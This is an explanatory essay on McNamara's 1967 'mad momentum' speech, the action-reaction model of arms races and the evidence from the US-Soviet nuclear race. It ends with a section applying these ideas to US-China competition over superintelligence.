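# McNamara's "mad momentum" speech and the action-reaction model of arms races, applied to US-China competition in AI

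## What McNamara said in San Francisco in 1967

On 18 September 1967 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, spoke in San Francisco to the editors and publishers of the news agency United Press International. He announced that the United States would build a limited defence against Chinese missiles, and he spent most of the speech warning against the nuclear arms race. Two terms from the speech came into use in arms control. The "action-reaction phenomenon" is the tendency of an actual or even potential build-up by one superpower to trigger a build-up by the other. "Mad momentum" is the pressure inside a country to buy and deploy more of a working weapon than prudence requires. Some writers now reason in similar ways about US-China competition in artificial intelligence (AI), though few mention McNamara.

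The two ideas give different causes for an arms race. If action-reaction drives the race, a country that holds back can expect its rival to ease off, but if the pressure comes from inside each country, the rival may keep building anyway.

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is meant to shoot down incoming ballistic missiles. *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls* (Gwertzman, 1967), in the Washington Star, described the two interceptors in the American design. The Spartan would intercept warheads a few hundred miles away, and the Sprint would go after any that got within 25 miles of the target. Neither had yet attempted an interception.

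US strategy rested instead on what McNamara called assured destruction. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), as the San Francisco address is often titled, he defined it as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike. The ability had to be real, and the other side had to believe in it. A missile shield could therefore look threatening, whatever the reason for building it, because a country that can stop most of the missiles fired at it in retaliation has weakened its rival's assured destruction.

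### From opposition to a thin system

Since 1961, McNamara had argued to congressional committees against deploying an ABM system. By late 1966 his position was hard to maintain. The Soviet Union was building an ABM system around Moscow, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) wanted an American one, and Congress had voted $165 million towards it. McNamara complained that when he asked members what the money was for, they did not know.

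McNamara made his case to President Lyndon Johnson on 6 December 1966, with the Joint Chiefs of Staff present. According to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966), General Earle Wheeler, the Chiefs' chairman, proposed a missile defense for 25 cities that would cost $10 billion over ten years, and estimated that it might save 30 to 50 million lives in a nuclear war. McNamara replied that if the United States built the system, the Soviet Union did not respond, and the United States then struck first, about 70 million Soviet citizens would die but only 15 million Americans. He argued that Soviet planners would not accept this and would add missiles until they could again kill about 80 million Americans. The United States would then have to enlarge both its missile defense and its offensive forces. He predicted "two decades of escalatory action" that would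 cost each side $30 to $40 billion and leave neither safer.

The argument depended on whether the Soviet Union would respond. President Johnson asked whether the United States would be better off if the Soviet Union did not. McNamara agreed that it would, but called the possibility "inconceivable". Wheeler thought nobody could predict the Soviet response with confidence. General Harold Johnson, the Army chief, pointed to constraints on what the Soviet Union could do. McNamara cited an Air Force study and a national intelligence estimate, both of which had concluded that the Soviet Union would have to respond.

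President Johnson kept asking for a middle course, and McNamara had a limited system ready as a fallback. It would protect US missile silos, stop a single missile launched by accident, deal with a small Soviet attack meant as blackmail, and guard against any intercontinental missiles China might have between 1975 and 1985. In his January 1967 budget message, Johnson put off deployment, proposed talks with Moscow, and set aside about $375 million in case the talks failed.

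They did not get far. In June Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, where McNamara explained over lunch why missile defences were destabilising. The National Security Archive's *Strategic stability during middle cold war* (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused. Gwertzman reported that Kosygin saw nothing provocative in the Soviet Union building its own missile defences.

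By 2 August McNamara had drafted a speech announcing a thin system against China. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, told the president about it in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* (1967). He added that China had behaved cautiously in every recent crisis, that American retaliatory power would in all likelihood deter it, and that there was "no reason for panic". Pentagon sources told Gwertzman that China might have 10 to 50 rudimentary intercontinental missiles by the mid-1970s, enough to kill 5 to 10 million undefended Americans, and that the $5 billion system would cut the deaths to under a million. In November the Pentagon named the system Sentinel.

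### Why he argued against his own announcement

Nearly three-quarters of the San Francisco speech concerned the nuclear balance with the Soviet Union. McNamara began with the arms race in general, which he said had made neither country more secure. He then argued that a heavy missile defence system would be futile, but announced a thin one. Morton Halperin, who had worked on the question as a Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense, called the speech the most puzzling event in the affair in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM* (1972). He explained it by bureaucratic and domestic politics, arguing that the decision came out of bargaining among people who wanted different things, and that a president in that position tends to make the smallest decision that will suffice.

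The Austin record fits this reading well. McNamara told Johnson that about 25 per cent of Congress would oppose an ABM system, about 40 per cent would follow the senators who strongly favoured one, and the rest were open to persuasion. He also warned that deciding against deployment would leave the president in a very difficult political position. A thin system gave the Chiefs and their allies in Congress a start on the larger system they wanted, but let McNamara keep the principle that defending cities against the Soviet Union was futile. The speech was his chance to put that principle on record before anyone could treat Sentinel as a first instalment of the larger system.

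The Chinese threat by itself does not explain the timing. In January McNamara had told the Senate Armed Services Committee that a decision on a Chinese-oriented system "need not be made this year". A newspaper editorial, *The Wrong Race*, cited that remark against him the day after the speech. Even Sentinel's purpose was unsettled. In San Francisco McNamara described protection for the silos of the Minuteman, the main US land-based missile, as an added benefit that Sentinel made possible. Days later he wrote in Life magazine that the United States would definitely deploy that protection, but after a trip to Europe he said that nobody had decided.

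Halperin wrote as an insider, which both strengthens and weakens his account. He admitted that some of what he wrote about officials' positions was guesswork, and that a study he relied on for confirmation was based partly on an interview with him. But the puzzle he identified is plain from the speech itself, and the meeting notes independently support his account of the bargaining.

### Action and reaction

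McNamara's argument about rivals starts from worst-case planning. A careful planner sizing a nuclear force cannot know what the enemy will have in five or ten years, and being caught short could be fatal, so McNamara held that security "depends upon assuming a worst plausible case". The rival's intentions hardly affect the plan. McNamara believed that the Soviet Union was not seeking the ability to disarm the United States in a first strike, but he said the question was in a sense irrelevant, because the United States would keep its retaliatory force strong either way.

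Such planning produced a surplus of weapons. In 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 656 missile launchers on 41 Polaris submarines, and about 600 long-range bombers. The part of this force on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, over five times the 400 that McNamara estimated would destroy more than a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Some of the margin was insurance against losses in a surprise attack, but McNamara acknowledged that some of it was a mistake and that the American force would have been smaller with better information about Soviet plans. Miller and Arbatov, in *Nuclear Perils in a New Era*, note that officials had rarely admitted such a thing.

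The rival then has to plan against the surplus. Soviet planners could count American missiles, but neither side could read the other's intentions, and a force built as insurance looks to the other side like one built to strike first. The rival therefore builds more too, and Washington bases its next worst-case plan on those new weapons. "Whatever be their intentions, whatever be our intentions," McNamara said, actions on either side "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side". He included "realistically potential actions", so a race can begin before either side has deployed anything.

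He applied this to a heavy ABM system, one big enough to protect American cities from a Soviet attack, which would cost about $40 billion. An enemy could defeat it by sending more warheads, or dummy warheads, than there were interceptors, and the Soviet Union would be "strongly motivated" to do so. Offence was also cheaper than defence. On the day of the Austin meeting, General John McConnell, the Air Force chief, had argued for a new missile by saying that $2.5 million of American offence could make the Soviet Union spend $80 million on defence. McNamara replied that this was his own point about ABM systems.

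McNamara said the process had already happened once in the other direction, when the Soviet Union built defences and the United States responded with the new Poseidon submarine missile and other ways of getting through them. "We have over-reacted," he told the Chiefs. But McConnell thought the Soviet defences had at least forced the United States to spend heavily.

McNamara gave another example in November, at the press conference where he announced the name Sentinel. In *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, McNamara (1967) described tests of what was probably a Soviet weapon that would orbit too low for some American early-warning radars to see. He guessed that Soviet planners wanted it because the United States kept a large bomber force, which needed warning time to take off. He said the United States had "countered their action with a reaction", a new type of radar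 that could see over the horizon. But work on the radar had begun several years before, and firm evidence of the Soviet tests was only a month or two old, so the Americans had reacted to a weapon they expected. They had also considered building their own orbital weapon and decided against it, which shows that a country can react to a rival without copying it.

The thin system was hard to reconcile with this argument. If each side reacts regardless of the other's intentions, calling Sentinel a defence against China should not have reassured Moscow. McNamara's better argument was that a system built to stop a few dozen crude missiles was too small to stop the Soviet force, so it left Soviet assured destruction intact. He also insisted that an agreement with Moscow to limit offensive and defensive weapons was as urgent as before, a line that the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM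 Deployment* highlights from the Pentagon transcript. But a thin system can grow into a thick one, and a Soviet planner who took "realistically potential actions" seriously would have to ask how likely that was, which depended on American politics.

### Mad momentum

Near the end of the speech, McNamara described a "mad momentum intrinsic to the development of all new nuclear weaponry". If a weapon works well, he said, pressure comes "from many directions" to buy and deploy it "out of all proportion to the prudent level required". In this passage, the pressure arises at home and begins with the weapon's technical success, so it does not require a rival to react.

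McNamara expected this momentum to affect Sentinel, and warned of strong pressure to expand it into a heavy system aimed at the Soviet Union. His deputy, Cyrus Vance, had described at the Austin meeting how this might happen. In his account, which does not depend on any Soviet action, the cities left out of a 25-city system would press Congress for protection, and the system would grow from a $10 billion programme into a $20 billion one.

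Pressure to expand the system was visible within days. Senator Strom Thurmond told the Senate that a thin system was not enough. An editorial he put into the Congressional Record (*Anti-Ballistic-Missile System for the United States*, 1967) quoted Senator John Pastore, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, calling the limited system "a starter" towards a full one. Senator William Fulbright, who opposed the decision, predicted that the system would "be thick before long". Senate Majority Leader Mike Mansfield, however, supported the thin system because he thought it might lead to negotiations, according to Time's *Defense: The Missing Card*.

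It is not entirely clear who was applying the pressure that McNamara said came from "many directions", or why. Halperin found that contractors had limited influence, though they supplied arguments to supporters inside the administration and helped stir up concern in Congress. The main contractor, AT&T, depended less on military work than most, but wanted the job because its defence role helped it resist an antitrust suit that would have broken up the company. Supporters of a heavy system also pointed to the Soviet one, and the editorial that Thurmond reprinted argued that the Soviet Union would gain strategic superiority if the United States failed to match it. Some of what McNamara called momentum was therefore a reaction to the Soviet Union that reached him through Congress. The evidence from 1967 shows strong demand for more than he thought prudent, but not how much of that demand would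 have remained if the Soviet Union had stopped building.

McNamara had once pushed in the same direction. On 5 December 1962 he discussed the size of the nuclear force with President John F. Kennedy, in a conversation that Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). McNamara told Kennedy that the estimates were full of uncertainty and advised him to "take that requirement and double it and buy it". He thought the United States should have twice what any reasonable person would say it needed, and considered the money well spent. He worried about having too few weapons, and in the part of the conversation that Krepon prints, he does not ask how the Soviet Union would respond to the doubled force.

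By 1967 McNamara was describing the consequences of the advice he had given in 1962. Krepon writes that he had been worn down, partly by his failure to hold back the services' demands for nuclear weapons. But in 1962 the pressure to overbuild came from McNamara himself, the civilian in charge, out of ordinary caution. In 1967 he still told his audience to plan for the worst plausible case, but he now counted the rival's response among the drawbacks of building more weapons.

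### A formal version

McNamara used no equations, but a model that fits his first claim already existed. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and meteorologist, had worked it out between the world wars. Let x and y be the arms of two countries. Then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two arsenals grow. The terms k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, a and b measure how much cost restrains each country, and g and h stand for each country's own motives for arming, such as ambition, old grievances or pressure from its armed services.

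If the first country adds one weapon and keeps it, the second eventually adds l/b in response. The first then has reason to add k/a times that amount, or kl/(ab) weapons. If kl exceeds ab, each round of additions is larger than the last and arms grow without limit. If kl is smaller than ab, the additions shrink and the arsenals level off, the first country's at x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl), so a race driven entirely by reaction can still stop.

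Here are two pairs of countries, with a and b both set to 1.

| | Reaction (k = l) | Own motives (g = h) | Level at which both settle | Level of one side if the other disarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacting pair | 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Non-reacting pair | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

In both pairs, each side has 20 once the arsenals stop changing, so an observer who saw only those totals could not tell the pairs apart. But half of each arsenal in the first pair exists because of the other side's, while none of it does in the second.

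Mad momentum enters the equations as a larger g, or as a smaller a if enthusiasm for a weapon makes people care less about its cost. In a reacting pair, if g rises from 10 to 13 in the first country alone, that country ends at 24 instead of 20, and its rival ends at 22 instead of 20, even though the rival's own motives have not changed. Vance's 25 cities would have affected Moscow in the same way. In the non-reacting pair, the same increase adds 3 to the first country and nothing to the second.

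With a small change, the equations can also represent worst-case planning. If each country in the reacting pair responds to an estimate of its rival's arms that is always 10 too high, both settle at 30. Better intelligence would bring them back to 20 without changing what either side wants. McNamara had this effect in mind when he said that more accurate information would have allowed the United States to build a smaller force. The equations still leave out much of his argument. They treat arms as a single quantity, whereas his main example was a defensive system that provokes offensive missiles. They also omit deliberate bargaining, such as the agreement he wanted and the 1972 treaty that limited ABM systems.

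Two countries' build-ups can match even if neither is reacting to the other. The test is what one side does when the other holds back. If the Soviet Union was reacting to the United States, an American decision not to build a heavy ABM system would have led to a smaller Soviet force. Otherwise, the decision would not have changed Soviet plans.

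## Did the nuclear arms race work as he described?

The United States never built the heavy ABM system that McNamara opposed, and the Soviet missile force grew anyway. The Soviet Union had roughly 200 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in the mid-1960s, and by 1971 it had more long-range missiles than the United States. McNamara's supporters and critics drew opposite lessons from this growth and were still arguing decades after the Cold War ended.

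### Uncertainty, fear and votes

In a 1969 Scientific American article quoted by Arms Control Wonk, George Rathjens, an MIT professor who had served on defence science panels, wrote that nobody could curtail the arms race without reducing each side's uncertainty about the other's intentions and capabilities. This matches McNamara's account of worst-case planning, and it implies that weapons that are hard to count make the race worse. Warheads are hard to count because satellite photographs of missile silos don't show how many each missile carries.

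Paul Warnke, later President Jimmy Carter's chief arms negotiator, made the same argument about bargaining. Officials often defended a new weapon as something to trade away in talks with Moscow. Warnke replied that unnecessary weapons would bring "only a comparable response from the other side", and that the talks would then speed up the race. His best-known essay, "Apes on a Treadmill" (Foreign Policy, 1975), takes its title from his image of the two powers.

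The historian Richard Rhodes used Warnke's phrase as the title of one part of *Arsenals of Folly* (2007), his history of the later arms race, as John Newhouse noted in *A Somber Trip Down Memory Lane* (Arms Control Today). But Rhodes's explanation depends less on imitation than Warnke's does. In a talk published under the book's title (Rhodes, Rosenthal and Myers 2007), he asked why both sides built so many weapons when their leaders knew that a few would be enough. He had once asked McNamara why the United States, with several hundred ballistic missiles to the Soviet Union's four, had not been more aggressive in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. McNamara answered that neither he nor President Kennedy would have accepted a decision that led to even one bomb falling on an American city. Rhodes used this answer as evidence that a small number of weapons is enough to deter, and did not rely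 on McNamara's 1967 theory of how the arsenals grew.

Part of Rhodes's answer is fear, the sense that a country with fewer weapons than its rival must be vulnerable. He also blames what he calls a category mistake, in which planners treated nuclear weapons as if they were conventional ones. Paul Nitze, who shaped American nuclear policy for decades, had inspected Hiroshima and firebombed Tokyo after the war. Rhodes says Nitze concluded that an atomic bomb did no more damage than a large firebombing raid, and believed from then on that the United States should have as many as possible. War planners also counted the damage from blast but left out fire, which made each weapon look less destructive than it was.

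Rhodes also blames domestic politics. *Threat Inflation* (2008), a review of the book, quotes his claim that exaggerating the Soviet threat sustained defence budgets and "delivered reliable votes". The Nation's *A Colder War* gives two examples: the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, which in fact favoured the United States, and misleading claims in the 1970s that the Soviet Union had gained a dangerous superiority. Rhodes said in his talk that no Soviet leader before Mikhail Gorbachev had ever questioned the defence budget.

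Fear of falling behind is a reaction to a rival, so that part of Rhodes's account supports action-reaction. Threat inflation is closer to mad momentum, because officials who exaggerate the enemy to get money may not ask for less when the enemy actually cuts its forces. But McNamara thought the pressure for more weapons began with a weapon that worked, whereas Rhodes emphasises officials and politicians who gained from public fear.

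Rhodes also describes one strong reaction, highlighted in *Notes on nukes, IR, and AI from Arsenals of Folly*, a reader's summary of the book. After Moscow agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba, the Soviet negotiator told his American counterpart, "you will never do this to us again", and a 25-year Soviet build-up followed. If the crisis drove that build-up, Soviet missile numbers rose in the late 1960s in response to a lead the United States already had, and a pause in American building would not have stopped the rise.

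### Wohlstetter's count

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter, to whom McNamara had given the Defense Department's highest honour in 1965, became a fierce critic of the theory. In 1974 he called action-reaction a "portentous tautology". In a 1976 essay, reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), he tested the claim that American planners habitually overestimated Soviet forces and then built too much in response.

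Wohlstetter collected the long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that US defense secretaries had given Congress from 1962 on, and compared them with what the Soviet Union had deployed by mid-1972. Each of the 51 forecasts had a low and a high figure. The low figure never exceeded the actual number, the midpoint exceeded it twice, and the high figure reached it nine times.

American forecasts of Soviet ICBM numbers did not improve with practice, although they could appear to. Wohlstetter imagined a rival that adds 100 missiles every year and a forecaster who always predicts it will add ten. In the first year, the forecaster predicts 10 per cent of the true total. By the tenth year, 900 missiles already exist, so he predicts 910 out of 1,000. His forecast is now 91 per cent of the total, but he still misses 90 of the 100 new missiles. When Wohlstetter excluded the silos that American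 intelligence already knew to be finished or under construction, the typical forecast covered only about a third of what the Soviet Union went on to add.

McNamara made many of these forecasts himself. In January 1964 he reminded Congress that earlier estimates of Soviet ICBMs had been too high, then gave an estimate for 1967 that was 120 silos too low. In the year before the San Francisco speech, the Soviet Union added 380 silos. Wohlstetter thought officials were overcorrecting for the missile gap and assuming that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to destroy some American cities. He also blamed the action-reaction theory, which led officials to reason that Moscow would not try to catch up because it knew Washington would respond.

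This is strong evidence that the United States did not spend the 1960s reacting to inflated official forecasts. It is weaker evidence against McNamara's 1967 admission that the American force had grown too large because of poor information about Soviet plans. Wohlstetter traced McNamara's generalisations about overestimates to the missile gap, but his own count begins just after it. He noted, though, that American intelligence in those earlier years had also missed many shorter-range Soviet missiles aimed at Europe.

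Wohlstetter's spending figures are stronger evidence against the idea of a race. In 1976 dollars, the US budget for strategic forces fell from $32.6 billion in 1952 to $7.7 billion in 1976. Although 1952 was a Korean War peak, spending in the late 1950s was still about three times the 1976 level. When Warnke suggested that two countries building at different speeds could still be racing, Wohlstetter replied that the United States and the Soviet Union had been moving in opposite directions.

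Wohlstetter used the same record to argue against the idea of mad momentum. The United States had bought many new weapons since the 1950s, but it had also retired nearly 1,500 medium bombers, two early types of ICBM and most of its air defences. The total explosive power of its stockpile had peaked at two and a half times the 1972 level. Wohlstetter argued that new technology had, on balance, made the force cheaper, less indiscriminate and harder to destroy in a surprise attack. He thought critics missed this because public debate was mostly about decisions to buy weapons and paid little attention to their retirement.

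But a falling budget does not mean that the Soviet Union had less to react to. Between about 1960 and 1972, the number of American offensive warheads rose by roughly half, though the average warhead became much less powerful. In Richardson's equations, each country responds to the size of its rival's arsenal, not to the rival's latest purchases, so a country that starts behind keeps building even when its rival has stopped. That fits Soviet growth until the two forces were about equal, but it does not easily explain why the Soviet Union went on to build about 50 per cent more ICBMs than the United States had.

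The best-known summary of the problem comes from Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary and a supporter of arms control, who told the House Budget Committee in 1979 that Soviet spending had not responded to American restraint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) quote the testimony in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*. It is strong evidence against the hope that Moscow would match American cuts. However, Brown was talking about spending, and in the 1970s the United States spent less on strategic forces while putting many more warheads on its missiles.

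### What drove the Soviet numbers

After the Cold War, John Hines, a former US Army officer who had specialised in the Soviet Union, led interviews with retired Soviet generals, weapons specialists and party officials for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. In his doctoral thesis on the same material, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), he concluded that Soviet nuclear force building was "relatively unresponsive" to what the United States did or said. He found that the Soviet defence industry was the main influence on the quantity of weapons.

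Burr and Savranskaya (2009) summarise the interviews in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Soviet factories delivered more weapons than the armed services had requested, including some the services did not want. Rival design bureaus produced different ICBMs for the same missions. When some officials proposed cutting the number of missiles, industry managers objected that workers would lose their jobs. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, was in poor health for much of the 1970s, and the committees that should have controlled the industry mostly approved what it proposed.

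Hines's account is the best evidence that pressure inside a country can keep an arms build-up going. McNamara described this pressure as demand for a weapon that works well, but Soviet industry also kept obsolete weapons in production because stopping would have disrupted the factories.

The interviews also contain evidence that the Soviet Union reacted to the United States. Former officials said Moscow wanted more ICBMs because it believed the Americans were determined to stay ahead, and nearly all of them thought Washington was preparing for a first strike. Hines's Pentagon study found that Moscow responded to improvements in the quality of American weapons, even if Soviet industry determined how many weapons it built. His witnesses also had reasons to shift blame to industry. Many were officers who had resented the industrialists' power, and one, General Makhmut Gareev, said the armed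 forces had been "taken over by the enemy" when the defence industry's leader became defence minister. Andrew Marshall, who had commissioned the study, was not fully persuaded that industry had decided the size of the force.

An earlier Pentagon history, completed in 1981 by Ernest May, John Steinbruner, Thomas Wolfe and Alfred Goldberg, found no single cause of the arms race. Trachtenberg and colleagues quote its conclusion that the facts reveal "complex patterns of mutual influence". The historians rejected sweeping generalisations about action-reaction cycles, the momentum of technology and "inexorable Soviet designs". Their findings contradict McNamara's stronger claim that actions on one side "necessarily trigger reactions" on the other, but support his milder claim that the two countries "mutually influence one another's strategic plans".

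Trachtenberg and colleagues use the 1981 history and the Hines interviews in a broader attack on the theory. They wrote for the National Institute for Public Policy, which supports the modernisation of US nuclear forces, and they present the study as an answer to opponents of modernisation. One of them, Keith Payne, had co-written "Victory Is Possible", an article arguing that the United States could win a nuclear war. Much of their evidence comes from interviews with former officials, some of whom had worked on the policies in dispute. One interviewee called the theory "deeply flawed", and another called it "foolish".

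They do not deny that the two sides interacted, and they concede that any sensible government takes its rival's forces into account. They criticise the idea that American programmes led the race and that American restraint would have ended it. They report finding no evidence that restraint by one side brought restraint by the other. This is a serious objection to Warnke. It applies less to McNamara, because he thought each side drove the other and wanted a negotiated agreement.

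### Several warheads on one missile

McNamara's two claims are easier to tell apart in the history of multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) than in missile totals or spending, because the original argument for MIRVs became much weaker while the United States was still deploying them. A missile with MIRVs carries a small powered platform that steers itself after the main rocket burns out and releases the warheads one at a time, each on a path to its own target.

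A missile that carries several warheads can exhaust a defence. Suppose a city has 100 interceptors and each one stops a single warhead. An attacker whose missiles carry one warhead each needs 110 missiles to get ten warheads through. The attacker needs only 11 missiles if each carries ten warheads.

Soviet work on missile defences gave the United States a good reason to want MIRVs, which are warheads that share a missile but can be aimed at separate targets. The Poseidon submarine missile, which McNamara cited as an American over-reaction, carried about ten. But defences were never the only reason. Some Polaris missiles already made a defender's job harder by dropping three warheads around a single target, with no separate aiming. Separate aiming let one missile attack several targets, including Soviet missile silos, and the Air Force wanted that ability whether or not the Soviet Union had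 missile defences. MIRVs also helped McNamara hold the Minuteman force at 1,000 in his budget battles, because they added warheads without adding missiles.

The United States began to deploy MIRVs in 1970. In May 1972 it signed the ABM Treaty with the Soviet Union, which limited each country to two missile defense sites with 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site per country, and the Soviet system around Moscow had only 64 interceptors. The Soviet defenses that had justified MIRVs were now small and limited by treaty. By that time, according to *Arms Control*, an encyclopedia entry, the United States had opened a "warhead gap" over the Soviet Union, and it kept adding warheads.

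By the late 1970s the United States had about 550 Minuteman missiles with three warheads each and 496 Poseidon missiles with about ten each, or roughly 6,600 warheads on 1,046 missiles. MIRVs had therefore added more than 5,500 warheads beyond one per missile. If each Soviet interceptor could stop one warhead, offsetting the 200 interceptors that the ABM Treaty first allowed would have taken 200 extra warheads, less than 4 per cent of the increase.

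An American planner could still have defended some of the rest as insurance against the Soviet Union breaking or leaving the treaty. McNamara's theory included "realistically potential actions", which would cover a hidden or future Soviet defence. The Interim Agreement, signed on the same day as the ABM Treaty, also opened a new rivalry. It froze the number of missile launchers on each side for five years, which left the Soviet Union with more. It put no limit on warheads, so MIRVs became the obvious way for the United States to compensate.

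Action-reaction helps to explain how the programme began and what the Soviet Union did next. Moscow tested its first MIRVs in 1973 and put them on missiles large enough to carry up to ten, which fits Hines's finding that it responded to American advances in quality. American planners then feared that these missiles could destroy the Minuteman silos, and that fear became a main argument for a new missile, the MX. But the reaction McNamara had stressed, in which one side's defence causes the other to build more offensive weapons, cannot explain most of the growth after 1972.

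Mad momentum explains the programme's survival better than action-reaction does. The weapon worked, two armed services were buying it, and the programme outlasted its best-known justification. But its supporters could now cite the Soviet lead in launchers instead, so its survival does not prove that domestic pressure alone would have kept it going.

### What the ABM Treaty stopped

The treaty did stop the competition it covered. The United States closed its only ABM site in 1976, within months of opening it, and the Soviet Union kept the small system around Moscow. Neither country built a nationwide defence for the next quarter century. In 1967 Kosygin had seen nothing provocative in missile defence, but within five years his government had agreed to limit it. Burr and Savranskaya mention Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, as one possible influence. Keldysh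 opposed large investments in ABM systems, and Brezhnev came to rely on him.

The two 1972 agreements pleased arms control theorists. James Cameron of King's College London notes that they fitted the economist Thomas Schelling's view that arms control should aim for stability between the superpowers. By the 1980s Soviet officials were firmly defending the ABM Treaty. When President Ronald Reagan proposed a space-based missile shield, Moscow objected. According to Arms Control Today, most orthodox American strategists warned that a large defence would set off an enormous growth in offensive weapons. McNamara had made the same argument against a heavy ABM system in his San Francisco speech.

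The treaty did not stop the growth of offensive forces. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), American opponents of missile defence had promised that, without it, the Soviet Union would stop deploying ICBMs, and supporters sold the treaty to the Senate on that basis. The Interim Agreement held down the number of launchers, but the Soviet Union replaced older missiles with larger ones carrying MIRVs, and both countries' warhead totals rose steeply. The negotiators had limited launchers, which satellites could count, and the competition moved to the number of warheads inside each missile, which satellites could not see.

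The end of the ABM Treaty gives some support to both sides. In 1993 the United States and Russia signed START II, which would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but never came into force. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and Russia announced the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. The United States later reduced its own land-based missiles to one warhead each anyway. Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon and White House official, told Trachtenberg and colleagues that Moscow had not done the same, and cited this as proof that it does not react to American restraint. But Russia had agreed in START II to make the same reduction, and it abandoned that commitment when the limits on missile defence ended.

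## The argument that US-China AI competition may drive itself

Nuclear specialists still return to the San Francisco speech, and Arms Control Wonk calls it the best definition of action-reaction. Writers on AI rarely cite it, though many read about the nuclear arms race. Rhodes's history of the first atomic bomb has a following among people who build AI or work on its governance. His *Arsenals of Folly* is less useful to them because it deals mostly with decades when nuclear weapons were no longer new. Popular discussion of US-China competition often invokes the Soviet-American race, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), while scholars mostly reject "arms race" as a label for AI as a whole.

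Those who argue that US-China AI competition may come to drive itself reason much as McNamara did, though they don't name him. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describe something close to action-reaction. The historian Niall Ferguson comes closest to describing mad momentum, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026).

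### Fear of a decisive lead

The two papers on rivalry are about superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. Americans who want their country to build it first often claim it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman ask what would happen if both governments believed this claim, without endorsing it themselves.

The advantage would be decisive only if superintelligence could stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. McNamara feared that a perfect ABM system would do this to the Soviet Union, and China could not risk waiting to see whether superintelligence would do it to China. Katzke and Futerman expect China to try to keep pace, steal the American work, or attack the data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. Theft is hard to prevent, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to Moscow. But if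 the United States did prevent it, China would have one fewer option and a stronger reason to attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also expect rivals to disable a project that threatened to give one country a monopoly, so the reaction would be sabotage instead of a matching build-up.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might escape this problem. China might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The project might stay secret, but data centres on that scale and their electricity use are easy to see. Or China might hold off attacking because it expected to win, which would require a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a comfortable American lead would leave time to make the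 technology safe. The third case is a problem for his argument, because a larger lead gives China more reason to attack the project.

One of their examples shows how such a race could start. In it, the US government thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. If the Chinese government began with the same estimates, seeing the American project would raise its estimate of the chance that the other side will build from 20 per cent to nearly 100, and it would accept a much larger risk of losing control to get there first. American officials then see the Chinese project and raise their own estimate. Each government now has a stronger reason to race than it had at the start, because of the other's project.

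Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. They assign the following payoffs to each combination of choices, with the American payoff given first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If p is the chance that China holds back, restraint is worth 10p to the United States and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. The authors therefore think that even inspections that are far from perfect could keep both countries out of a race. But if each country expects the other to race, both will race, even though each would prefer mutual restraint, which is worth 10.

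The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone, which is set at 2. If it were 9, the United States would need to be more than 50 per cent sure of Chinese restraint. Above 10, no amount of trust would be enough to justify restraint. Aschenbrenner would presumably choose a high number, because he expected the owners of superintelligence to "wield complete dominance over those who don't". Katzke and Futerman choose a low one because they think the winner would have risked a war, might lose control of its own system, and would have given a few people enough power to end democracy at home. People who accept the game can still disagree about whether to race because they disagree about how likely those dangers are.

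Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than missile silos, and that the tests used to measure it are imprecise and often wrong. AI that helps design better AI might also quickly turn a small lead into a very large one. Planners who assume the worst have to allow for both measurement error and a rival's lead growing quickly, so they overestimate the rival by more. In Richardson's equations, this raises the level of arms on both sides.

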